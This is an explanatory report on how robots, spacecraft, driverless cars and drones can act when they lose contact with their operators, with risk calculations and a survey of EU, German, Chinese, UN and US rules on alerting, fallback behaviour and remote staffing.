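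## What can a robot do when it cannot reach anyone?

A robot that has lost its link, or whose calls go unanswered, can only follow instructions that its designers or operator gave it beforehand. Designers have seven main options, and many robots combine several.

| Option | Sound when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop in place** | The robot is stable without power and nothing is likely to hit it. | It is in traffic, in the air or in front of a fire exit. |
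| **Move to a safer place and stop** | A safer place is near, and the sensors, steering and brakes work. | The fault affects its ability to move safely. |
| **Return to where the link last worked** | The way back is open, the battery will last and the position estimate is right. | Something has caught on the robot, or it has lost track of its position. |
| **Try a few recovery moves** | Each move carries little risk, and the software limits their number and force. | Moving makes the damage worse. |
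| **Continue an approved task** | The fault does not affect the task, and conditions match those the operator approved. | The surroundings have changed. |
| **Signal to people nearby** | People are present and can help without danger. | Helpers would have to step into traffic. |
| **Store a record and report later** | Someone will probably recover the robot or its data. | Somebody needs the information now. |

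The pump-hall robot should stop where it is if a cable is caught round its track, but if it has only lost its link behind a wall, driving back a few metres is better.

### Safe mode

Spacecraft engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a controller on Earth often can't respond in time. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes the usual answer, safe mode. The software stops the current command sequence, turns off nonessential equipment, rotates the craft so it neither overheats nor freezes, and sets the radio to a known configuration. The engineers then look for the cause. Cassini, which orbited Saturn, could stay in safe mode for two weeks.

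Safe mode does not depend on a correct diagnosis. Cassini entered it six times between 1998 and 2010, and the same response protected the craft each time, although the causes differed. Two entries followed operator errors, two followed cosmic-ray hits, one came from a misaligned star sensor, and one came from an oversensitive setting in the software that controlled the craft's orientation.

An orbiter can also tolerate false alarms. JPL's *Orbiter puts itself into precautionary mode* describes how Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's computer rebooted and the craft entered safe mode. One possible cause was a cosmic ray that produced a false voltage reading for nine microseconds. An unnecessary stop in a stable orbit mostly means lost observing time, so designers can use a sensitive trigger that would be dangerous in a car on an expressway.

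A stop can last too long even in space. Once Cassini reached Saturn, it needed three course corrections on every orbit, and a two-week recovery from safe mode could have taken it off its planned route. Engineers therefore added a step that ran an hour after safe mode began and raised the data rate to Earth from 5 bits per second to 1,896. This would cut the time needed to send a 50-byte status message from 80 seconds to about a fifth of a second. The added step let engineers find the cause sooner, though it didn't repair anything.

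### The command-loss timer

Safe mode is little help if the spacecraft can't receive commands. Cassini therefore had a countdown timer of several days that reset whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the software treated this as a reception problem. The timer works like a heartbeat in reverse, because the robot checks for signals from its operator.

The software then worked through a fixed series of changes. It entered safe mode, pointed the main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it began switching to spare radio parts, with a wait of five to seven hours after each group of changes. After almost six days, it switched to the backup computer and started again. It would continue until a command got through, then keep the configuration that had worked.

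The waits are as important as the changes. Each wait lasted at least twice as long as a signal took to travel to Earth and back, so the engineers had time to try the new configuration. A ground robot also needs to wait after each change, though for less time. If the pump-hall robot switched between two radios every two seconds, and the operator's system needed ten seconds to reconnect, the robot would never make contact even if both radios worked.

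According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, all of JPL's fault responses except the command-loss response eventually disable themselves, so that a false alarm can't make them run forever. If the command-loss response disabled itself, engineers would have no way to turn it back on.

### Should a car stop in its lane or pull over?

A driverless car has less time. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that if a lost connection or a long delay keeps their cars from communicating with remote staff in time, the cars are often meant to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. The office's report points out that this works only if the car can reach such a place without guidance, and it may have asked for help because it could not work out where to go. The report gives no figures for how often cars succeed.

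The earlier comparison between stopping in a fast lane and creeping to the hard shoulder treated the shoulder as perfectly safe, but some risk usually remains there. Let r_here be the risk of a collision per minute where the car stands, r_there the risk per minute in the safer place, m the risk of the move itself and T the time until rescue. For small risks,

R_stop = r_here × T

R_move = m + r_there × T

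The table compares a car in a live traffic lane with a robot on an empty shop floor. Rescue takes 30 minutes in both cases, and all the figures are invented.

| | Live traffic lane | Empty shop floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop in place** | 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 | 0.000001 × 30 = 0.00003 |
| **Move, then wait** | 0.005 + 0.0001 × 30 = 0.008 | 0.001 + 0.000001 × 30 = 0.00103 |

In the traffic lane, stopping is almost four times as risky as pulling over. On the shop floor, moving is about 34 times as risky as stopping, because the robot might hit a shelf on the way and would be no safer once it arrived.

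The car should pull over if rescue will take longer than

m / (r_here − r_there) = 0.005 / 0.0009

or about five and a half minutes. This counts every collision as equally bad. A van hitting a stationary car at speed will usually do more harm than a scrape at walking pace, which strengthens the case for moving. A pedestrian beside the car would weaken it.

It may still be worth waiting briefly before moving, since many links recover. Suppose that the link returns within 30 seconds nine times out of ten, and that the operator can then clear the car at once. Waiting 30 seconds and pulling over only if the link is still down carries a risk of

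0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.0013

whereas pulling over immediately carries at least 0.005. A robot that loses its link often should therefore have a short time-out before it does anything risky.

### What the choice depends on

To make this comparison, the software needs data on the kind of place the robot is in, whether a safer place is within reach, how long help will take and whether the robot can still move properly.

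The time until rescue is hard to estimate because the robot can't contact anyone. A company could give the robot typical rescue times for each district, but these would be far too short on an evening like the one in Wuhan, when many cars needed help at once. If the software has no good estimate, it should assume a long wait in a dangerous place.

The robot's own condition is even harder to judge. In the traffic example, pulling over is the better choice if its risk is below 0.027. Suppose the risk is 0.005 when the car's sensors work but 0.1 when one has an undetected fault. The average risk reaches 0.027 when the chance of such a fault is about 23%. A car whose self-test wrongly reports no fault would pull over even if a fault was almost certain.

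Overestimating the risk of moving also does harm. If the software estimates it at 0.05 when it is really 0.005, the car stays in the lane and is exposed to a risk of 0.03 instead of 0.008.

A lost link can be evidence of damage. A crash that breaks an antenna may also knock a camera out of alignment, so the software shouldn't assume that everything else still works. If the software lacks a single fact, pulling over can be the worst choice, as it was for the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

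Robots can check some of these facts before committing to a course of action. A car could test its brakes and steering at walking pace, and stop again if its measured motion did not match the command. The pump-hall robot could check whether a track was slipping before using its estimated position to return to where it last had a good signal.

### Lost-link procedures for drones

A drone that loses its link in the air has to keep flying or land, and other aircraft need to know which. *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists what a lost-link procedure should contain at a minimum: the route, the points where the drone will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. Air traffic controllers must have this information. Most of the drones covered also send transponder code 7400, which identifies a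 lost link.

Air traffic controllers care about how predictable a drone is, as well as which route it takes. After one study with controllers, the FAA suggested that they should receive lost-link information within two minutes, and that the drone's route should not include a turn for at least four minutes after that. In a separate simulation, the FAA tested modified versions of published flight procedures to tell controllers what a drone would do, and participants rated them as effective. These results reflect controllers' judgements and preferences and do not measure how many collisions the procedures prevent.

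Smaller drones follow simpler rules. When a Skydio drone loses its control link, the pilot sees an alert, and the drone tries to reconnect during a time-out whose length the operator can set. The procedure also covers the drone's return behaviour. Such rules will matter more as drones fly further away. Final US rules for flights beyond the operator's line of sight were still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

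Returning home is sound only if the drone can get there. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), an account of Team CoSTAR's robots for underground exploration, describes a drone called Proxima that calculated whether its battery would last for the trip back. The team used a cautious setting because an obstacle could force a longer route. Proxima also turned back if it failed to reach a waypoint within a time limit, which its software calculated by dividing the distance by the intended speed and multiplying the result by a safety factor.

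If the Proxima drone could no longer estimate its own position, it landed immediately rather than returning home, because it would not have known which way to fly.

### Returning to radio range underground

Team CoSTAR built Proxima for DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots searched tunnels, caves and mock underground stations for objects. Rock blocked the radio signal, so the teams had to plan for long periods without contact.

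*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* describes walking robots that checked their link by repeatedly sending test messages to the base station. After enough consecutive failures, a robot walked back along its own path until the link returned, unless the supervisor had allowed it to work out of range. Going back the same way is usually a good choice because the robot has already crossed that ground. The retreat can still fail if a door closes, a rock falls, or the robot came down a slope that it can't climb.

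A robot can also extend the network as it advances. *CERBERUS* (2022), which covers the team's earlier rounds, describes walking robots that carried small radio relays and dropped them along the way. The CTU-CRAS-NORLAB team also used relays, according to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021). That team had a separate long-range link too, which helped when the operator wanted to call back a robot that had left the main network.

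Relays have limits. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that in Team CSIRO Data61's first network, bandwidth halved at each hop between relays. At that rate, a link of 32 megabits per second would carry only 1 after five hops, which is too little for good video but ample for status messages. The network was also unreliable.

The team changed its approach and let robots work beyond radio range, store their data and come back to report. Its robots still carried relays, and at one event the larger tracked robots had five each. Afterwards the team found that the robots had dropped only a few of them. Most data had travelled through radios on the robots themselves or had arrived when a robot returned. For the next event, each ground robot carried one relay.

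### Getting free without help

A stuck robot can't return to radio range until it frees itself. If a CERBERUS robot did not move for a set time, its software started "Recovery Homing", which made it backtrack along its path. If the planning software classified the robot's starting position as impossible, perhaps because of a map error, it cleared the local map and retried the last command. In the final, the four walking robots spent between 6% and 15% of their autonomous time in recovery. The account doesn't include the number of these recoveries that would otherwise have needed a person.

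Recovery moves need a limit on force as well as on number. In a preliminary run, one of the team's robots caught a foot in a railway track. It kept trying to go forward, and its motors drew so much current that it shut down. A limit on motor current might have kept the robot switched on, even if it stayed stuck.

Repeated attempts also become less likely to work. Suppose that backing up can free a robot in 60% of stalls, with a 50% chance on each attempt, and is useless in the other 40%. The first attempt works 30% of the time. After three failures, the chance that this is a stall that backing up can fix is

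(0.6 × 0.5³) / (0.6 × 0.5³ + 0.4) ≈ 0.16

and the fourth attempt has about an 8% chance of success. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of breaking something, the robot should probably stop after three and save its battery for sending messages.

### Continuing an approved task

Stopping can be the most dangerous option when the robot has only one chance to finish its task. JPL's usual rule is to put the spacecraft in a safe state where it can receive commands, but its *Fault Protection* (1995) makes an exception for critical events, such as releasing a probe while flying past a moon. Morgan explains that during such events, completing the task takes priority over the spacecraft's safety.

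If neither a fault nor its remedy affects the current sequence of commands, the software can run the remedy alongside the sequence. Otherwise, it cancels a routine sequence and leaves it for the engineers to restart, but it pauses a critical one, deals with the fault and then resumes. Engineers decide in advance, when they have time to consider the consequences of failure, whether the software should cancel or pause a sequence.

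The underground teams gave their robots a similar but less drastic permission. In the final, CERBERUS's supervisor let robots explore out of range for 5 to 13 minutes at a time. The robots then had to come back, so a task could take twice its allotted time.

This seems to have helped the team explore, though the evidence is thin. On the first preliminary day, one robot was allowed to continue out of range and the team scored 7 points. On the second day, no robot was allowed to, and the team explored less new ground and scored 6, but it had also changed some planning and detection settings between the runs. In the final, which lasted twice as long and used more robots, the team scored 23 points and won.

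The permission makes an unreported stall harder to notice. If a robot with a 13-minute budget falls over after one minute, its supervisor may have no reason to worry for another 25 minutes. Short budgets limit this delay, but they bring the robots back more often and give the supervisor more work.

### Asking people nearby

When the radio link fails, someone near the robot may be able to help. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, wheeled robots that ran errands in an office building, relied on such help even in normal operation. They had no arms, so they asked people to press lift buttons and hold the doors.

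Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, report that a CoBot that simply waited at the lift completed 66 tasks on more than one floor. It waited one minute on average, although people normally used the lifts only once every 5 to 10 minutes. Many people were following the robot or curious about it.

In a later trial, after the novelty had worn off, the robot waited an average of 190 seconds and then went to look for someone in an office. Its waiting rule balanced delay against interrupting people. If fetching a helper takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes at the lift before setting off, so the total is at most about six. In simulation, the rule halved the number of offices the robot visited on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one, compared with going straight to an office.

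Newer robots need less of this help. *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators* (Arlt, Reister and colleagues) describes a robot that operates a lift by itself when it can and asks people for help when it can't.

Strangers on a pavement are less dependable than colleagues in an office. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed what looked like a delivery robot in front of a puddle on a university campus. They secretly controlled the robot, which appeared unsure whether to go on. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who looked inside could read about the problem and answer aloud. The researchers later added a waving flag and then a beep.

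In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times, or about once every half hour. Based on average foot traffic, an estimated 13,000 people passed, about 450 for each instance of help. The busiest path had nearly four times the traffic of the first location but slightly fewer helpers per hour, although the robot's signals also differed between the two.

Of 21 people interviewed after they had noticed the robot and left, nine had not realised it needed help. Two thought the waving flag was a greeting, and three thought the beep was a warning or just a way to get attention. Another nine guessed that the robot was in trouble but did nothing, five of them because it was somebody else's property. The other three were in a hurry.

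Yu and colleagues avoided asking passers-by directly for help so as not to pressure them, but a direct request might work better. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), participants refused only two of 216 requests, both from a stuck robot that needed a push. However, these participants had agreed to take part in a study, while the passers-by were on their way somewhere. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) found that people also held back because they lacked expertise, feared getting into trouble or worried about their safety.

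A useful sign would therefore give the owner's name, state that help is welcome and request one safe action. The slides in Veloso (2017) show a CoBot using lights to signal "blocked". Lights can show that something is wrong, but they can't convey all the information on such a sign. For a heavy robot or one in traffic, the best request may be "Please phone this number and say that robot 12 is stuck." The caller doesn't have to touch the robot, and the operator learns of the stall even though the robot has lost its connection.

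A passer-by's advice can be wrong, just as an operator's can, so the robot should still check for itself. Most of the people who helped in the puddle study told the robot to go ahead, and the researchers had arranged for that to be safe.

### Leaving a record

A robot that can't report a problem can still record what happened. Morgan says that a spacecraft's record should be complete enough for engineers to reconstruct the order of events after a fault. The pump-hall robot's record would include when it lost contact, its last motor readings and any recovery moves it tried.

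The record is useful only if someone receives it. In one of Team CoSTAR's runs, a four-legged Spot robot lost contact after 600 seconds and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 unsent reports of objects it had found. Another Spot later came close enough to collect data from it, and 10 of the reports reached the base station. *An Addendum to NeBula* doesn't explain what happened to the other 12.

Those 10 reports were recovered only because a second robot happened to be working nearby or someone sent it there. Team CSIRO Data61's robots shared stored data whenever they came within range of each other, so one could break down permanently without losing all its findings. Each robot should also share its position and condition. If a neighbour can report that "robot 4 was here two minutes ago with a hot motor", the operator has somewhere to start looking.

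Storing its findings does not let a robot help the people who are waiting. If a rescue robot finds a casualty and then loses its link, it should probably stop exploring and go back to report, because saving the casualty ten minutes matters more than mapping one more tunnel.

### Does more freedom create new hazards?

Each of these responses lets a robot act when nobody can stop it, and some will go wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a delivery robot that hesitated at a crime scene in September 2022 and then drove in past the police tape. Doing nothing would at least have kept it outside. Adding fallback behaviour also adds software that can fail, and much of that software will rarely run.

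The worry is justified, but forbidding independent action does not remove the risk. A car that always stops where it is also acts without human approval, and in a fast lane stopping may be the worst choice. Morgan gives a sensible limit for spacecraft, which is that onboard software should handle a fault only if people on the ground could not practically respond, or could not respond in time.

Designers can also narrow each permission by limiting how far a robot may go, how long it may take and how much force it may use, and they can require a person's approval before it resumes normal work. A car allowed to creep 50 metres to the hard shoulder has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one allowed to finish its trip. Engineers should deliberately cut the link during tests, including when the robot is stuck or has a faulty sensor, because a fallback that works only when nothing else is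 wrong may fail when it is needed.

A robot can endanger people nearby even when it makes the right choice. A technician may reach under a motionless robot just as a timer expires and it starts to back up. The robot needs a stop button that disables every automatic movement, and it should give a light or spoken warning well before it moves. The technician also needs to know what the robot will do next, just as an air traffic controller needs to know what a drone will do after it loses its link.

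## What do laws and standards require?

Three legal duties are relevant to unreported stalls: the robot must alert its operator when it is in difficulty, it must be able to manage if nobody responds, and the company must staff the remote post with suitable people. Driverless cars now have rules on all three, though several are not yet in force. A robot in a pump hall mostly falls under general machinery law.

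### The duty to tell the operator

The main law for industrial robots in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery. The directive it replaces assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement, while the new regulation adds rules for autonomous mobile machines. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, explains in a guide for manufacturers that Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely.

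The information the supervisor receives must give them a full and accurate picture of how the machine is working and where it is. It must also alert them to current or approaching situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and need their intervention. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to operate. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its surroundings, directly or by camera.

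The regulation, as corrected in 2023, set 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies. The EU has since amended it, and the latest consolidated text dates from 29 May 2026.

A cable around the pump-hall robot's track may not be dangerous, but it is unforeseen and needs a person to intervene, so the duty to alert seems to cover it. The word "approaching" could also cover the 15 minutes when the track slips before jamming. But a machine can only report what its sensors detect, and the regulation sets no minimum share of stalls that the machine must detect.

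Germany has had a similar duty for driverless vehicles since July 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but doesn't have to watch it all the time. The vehicle must alert the supervisor immediately if any of its functions is impaired. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to judge the proposal. The proposal and data come close to the useful message described earlier, which includes evidence and a requested action.

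These two provisions may still leave some stalls uncovered. A car whose planning software keeps comparing two equally good routes has no faulty part and could drive on without breaking any rule. Whether this stall counts as an impaired function is open to interpretation, and the car's self-test might not detect it.

### What standards say about status and mode changes

Laws rarely specify what the operator's screen should show, so designers often look to technical standards. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, which included standards from NASA, the FAA and the International Organization for Standardization as well as research papers. They sorted these into 21 types, then tried the same scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. The types closest to unreported stalls were a small part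 of both sets:

| Type of requirement | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the robot's status | 35 | 40 |
| Announcing a change of mode | 10 | 6 |
| Safe mode | 18 | 8 |
| Recovery from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Override and shutdown | 11 | 4 |

One of the best status requirements, from NASA, covers the robot's present state and projected future state, including failures, declining performance and the uncertainty of the projection. Its example compares the remaining battery power with the distance still to travel. An operator with that information would meet much of the 2003 definition of human-robot awareness, including its clause on certainty.

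NASA's requirement on mode changes is narrower because it applies only to safety-critical operations. A robot might not have to tell the operator when it switches from driving to replanning, even though an operator looking at a still picture would want to know.

Under another NASA requirement, a robot that exceeds its safety threshold must take protective action, such as a stop, "or request that the operator safely take control". Because of the "or", a robot could comply by stopping without alerting anyone. The status requirement should prevent this, but only if the designer applies both requirements.

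Mavridou and colleagues conclude that failure, restart and handover are under-specified. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. One broad clause can cover more situations than ten narrow ones, and nine of the 19 sources in the second set are papers from a single research conference, so the presence of only one requirement on recovery may reflect what researchers write up as much as what standards contain. Still, in emergency and first response, where the gap matters most, none of the second set's 61 requirements concerns mode changes or recovery from failure.

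### The duty to cope without contact

German law also requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio connection breaks. The act defines this as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. "Safest possible" is open to interpretation, but a company whose car stopped in a fast lane would at least have to explain why it could not reach a safer place.

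China's first mandatory standard for highly automated cars, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, and applies to cars that can drive themselves but may hand control back to a person on board (Level 3) and to cars that need no driver within their operating area (Level 4). It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). It reportedly requires a car to cope with its own systems when remote assistance fails. Such a rule would be directly relevant to incidents like the one in Wuhan, but it would help little if stopping in the lane counted as coping.

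On 24 June 2026, countries voted through two United Nations regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before it is sold and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither text is binding yet. UN News (2026) expected the new regulation, No. 185, to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that accepts the global regulation must start its own process to adopt all or part of it, but can decline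 to adopt it by giving written reasons.

The UN texts are vague about remote help. The draft of Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", the power to disable the system from a distance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed agreeing on terms for remote assistance, remote driving and fleet management as well. It also suggested possible new requirements for how a car should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco blackout were in this situation.

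Where a car may stop is also unsettled. A Canadian proposal from September 2026, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists a traffic lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as possible stopping places. It would require the car to select a suitable stopped state as well as try to reach it. In July, the group drafting guidance on the regulations had removed its text on the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of what to do when that choice may have contributed to a collision with the stationary car. Draft amendments from the next phase of work are due by January 2029, so manufacturers may have to decide for themselves for several years.

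### The duty to staff the remote post

Staffing rules cover who the operators are, how many there must be and how fast they must act. France regulates the first. According to DGITM (2024), the transport directorate of the French government, remote operators need authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle concerned, and a decree of August 2022 separates the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures.

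The United States has no such federal rule. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The office argues that these workers may not know American road rules. This concern is fair, but it doesn't explain the school bus mistake in Austin, because the agent who answered "No" was in Michigan.

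A licence also doesn't show that someone can diagnose a stuck robot or write a clear question to a technician. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published on 25 August, comes closer to covering those skills. It gives voluntary guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

Shanghai's 2026 measures reportedly require a company to have one remote safety officer for each car, or one for up to three cars with approval, and to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. At three cars per officer, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty, whereas Waymo has about 70 for a fleet of that size, or one for about every 43 cars. An officer could watch three cars but not 43, and so might notice if one of the three stopped without sending a help request.

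That safeguard is strong but expensive, and it becomes less valuable as cars get better at reporting problems. The 15-minute limit may do more good for the money. In the earlier example of a car stopped in a fast lane, reducing the wait from two hours to 15 minutes would cut expected collisions by seven-eighths.

However, this assumes that the staff arrive within 15 minutes, not just set out. It also assumes that the 15 minutes start when the car stops. If they start when the company learns of the stop, a car that does not report it can stand there for an hour before the company is late.

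### Which duties can an inspector test?

Some of these duties have clear pass-or-fail criteria, while others set a goal and leave the manufacturer to argue that it has met that goal.

| Duty | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot operate with its supervisory function off (EU) | Switch the function off and try to start the machine. |
| The vehicle stops safely if its link breaks (Germany) | Cut the link in several places and watch. Whether each place was the "safest possible" is a judgement. |
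| One remote officer for at most three cars (Shanghai) | Compare the staff rota with the number of cars on the road. |
| The supervisor has a full and accurate picture (EU) | There is no set measure. Trials with operators and hidden faults would give some evidence. |
| The car drives at least as well as a competent and careful human (UN) | The regulation treats this as a general concept, and the manufacturer explains how it applies it. |

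The drafters of the UN regulations told a session in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The Chinese standard combines assessment of a safety case with conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). At an earlier session, China's representative said the national rule was based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

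A safety case has advantages over a fixed set of tests. Nobody can list every way a car may get stuck, and a manufacturer that has to pass ten known tests may prepare only for those ten. But a safety case depends on how well people check it, and a British paper of September 2026 found mismatches between the requirements in Regulation No. 185 and the provisions for assessing them. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement.

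A test of reporting would be possible. An inspector could stage stalls of different kinds and require the robot to send a correct message within, say, ten seconds. To show with 95% confidence that the robot reports at least 95% of such stalls, it would have to report 59 in a row without a miss, because a robot that reported exactly 95% would manage that only

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or about 5% of the time. Fifty-nine staged stalls are affordable. The result would say nothing about kinds of stall that the inspector hadn't thought of, so it would support a safety case but could not replace one. The inspector should also count false alarms on normal runs, since a robot that called constantly would pass.

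### The position in the United States

No federal standard governs remote assistance, and the federal guidance now being considered would be voluntary. NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and one possible chapter of the new guidance is "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". This would be the first update to the federal guidance since 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency, the month before the consultation opened.

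NHTSA began work on performance standards for automated driving on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), and binding requirements may follow. American law requires such standards to be practicable and to use objective terms, so they would have to be closer to the staged-stall test than to the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver.

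For now, the main federal source of data is a standing order that requires companies to report crashes. From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, so the order has some effect. But it covers only crashes, and companies don't have to report a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything.

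California requires more. Its 2018 rules for testing without a driver required a link that gives the remote operator the car's location and status. A state law whose duties begin in July 2026 also requires companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services and to equip each car so that officials beside it can speak to a remote operator. If officials order cars out of an area, the company must pass on the instruction within two minutes.

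These duties give people on the street a way to report a stall that the car has not reported. They don't guarantee that anyone will answer quickly. In December 2025, San Francisco spent 53 minutes on hold on a hotline that already existed. A stuck car also can't move when it is ordered to leave.

State rules like these may not last. In July 2026 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, to avoid what he called a patchwork. Depending on how Congress writes it, companies that join might be exempt from California's duties before any federal ones replace them.

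### Flexibility, fixed limits and disclosure

All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. They say their software can do all of the driving safely and will ignore dangerous advice, which would make the number of interventions a poor measure of safety. Markey's office replies that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It adds that without common rules, each company sets its own limits, such as those on latency.

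In a letter, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote operators. He accepted that they "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but complained that nobody outside the companies can tell whether they are serving that purpose.

The best argument for flexibility comes from NHTSA's explanation of how it now grants exemptions from vehicle standards. It used to set one list of conditions for the whole life of an exempted vehicle. It found this "often impractical and inefficient" for automated cars, because a small, slow service can grow into something different within a few years. NHTSA now issues permissions that it can revise as the technology changes or safety problems arise. A staffing ratio has the same weakness as the old conditions, since a ratio that is sensible for a new fleet may be wasteful once its cars rarely get stuck.

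Although this is a good argument against fixed ratios, it is a poor argument against disclosure, because a regulator that adjusts its conditions as cars improve has more need to know how often they get stuck than one that sets a fixed limit.

The companies have reason to worry about publishing only the number of interventions. Suppose one company's cars request help 1,000 times in 100,000 miles and have one unreported stall, while another's request help 100 times over the same distance and have 20 unreported stalls. The second company would look ten times as autonomous on the published figure, although its cars are far more likely to leave someone stranded. A company could also improve its figure by having its cars request help less often, even when they should request it.

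The remedy is for companies to publish requests per mile, staff response times, and the number of long stops without a request. Together, these figures would show whether the second company's cars were really more independent. Companies can clearly release some of this data, because Waymo released its count of long stops during the blackout after first treating it as confidential.

The UN texts' reporting provisions include cases in which an active system needed remote interaction to get through a driving situation. But in the accompanying guidance, which countries may adopt in March 2027, the entry for this item is "N/A", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Without a common definition, one manufacturer could count every query a car sends and another only the queries that changed what the car did, so their figures would not be comparable.
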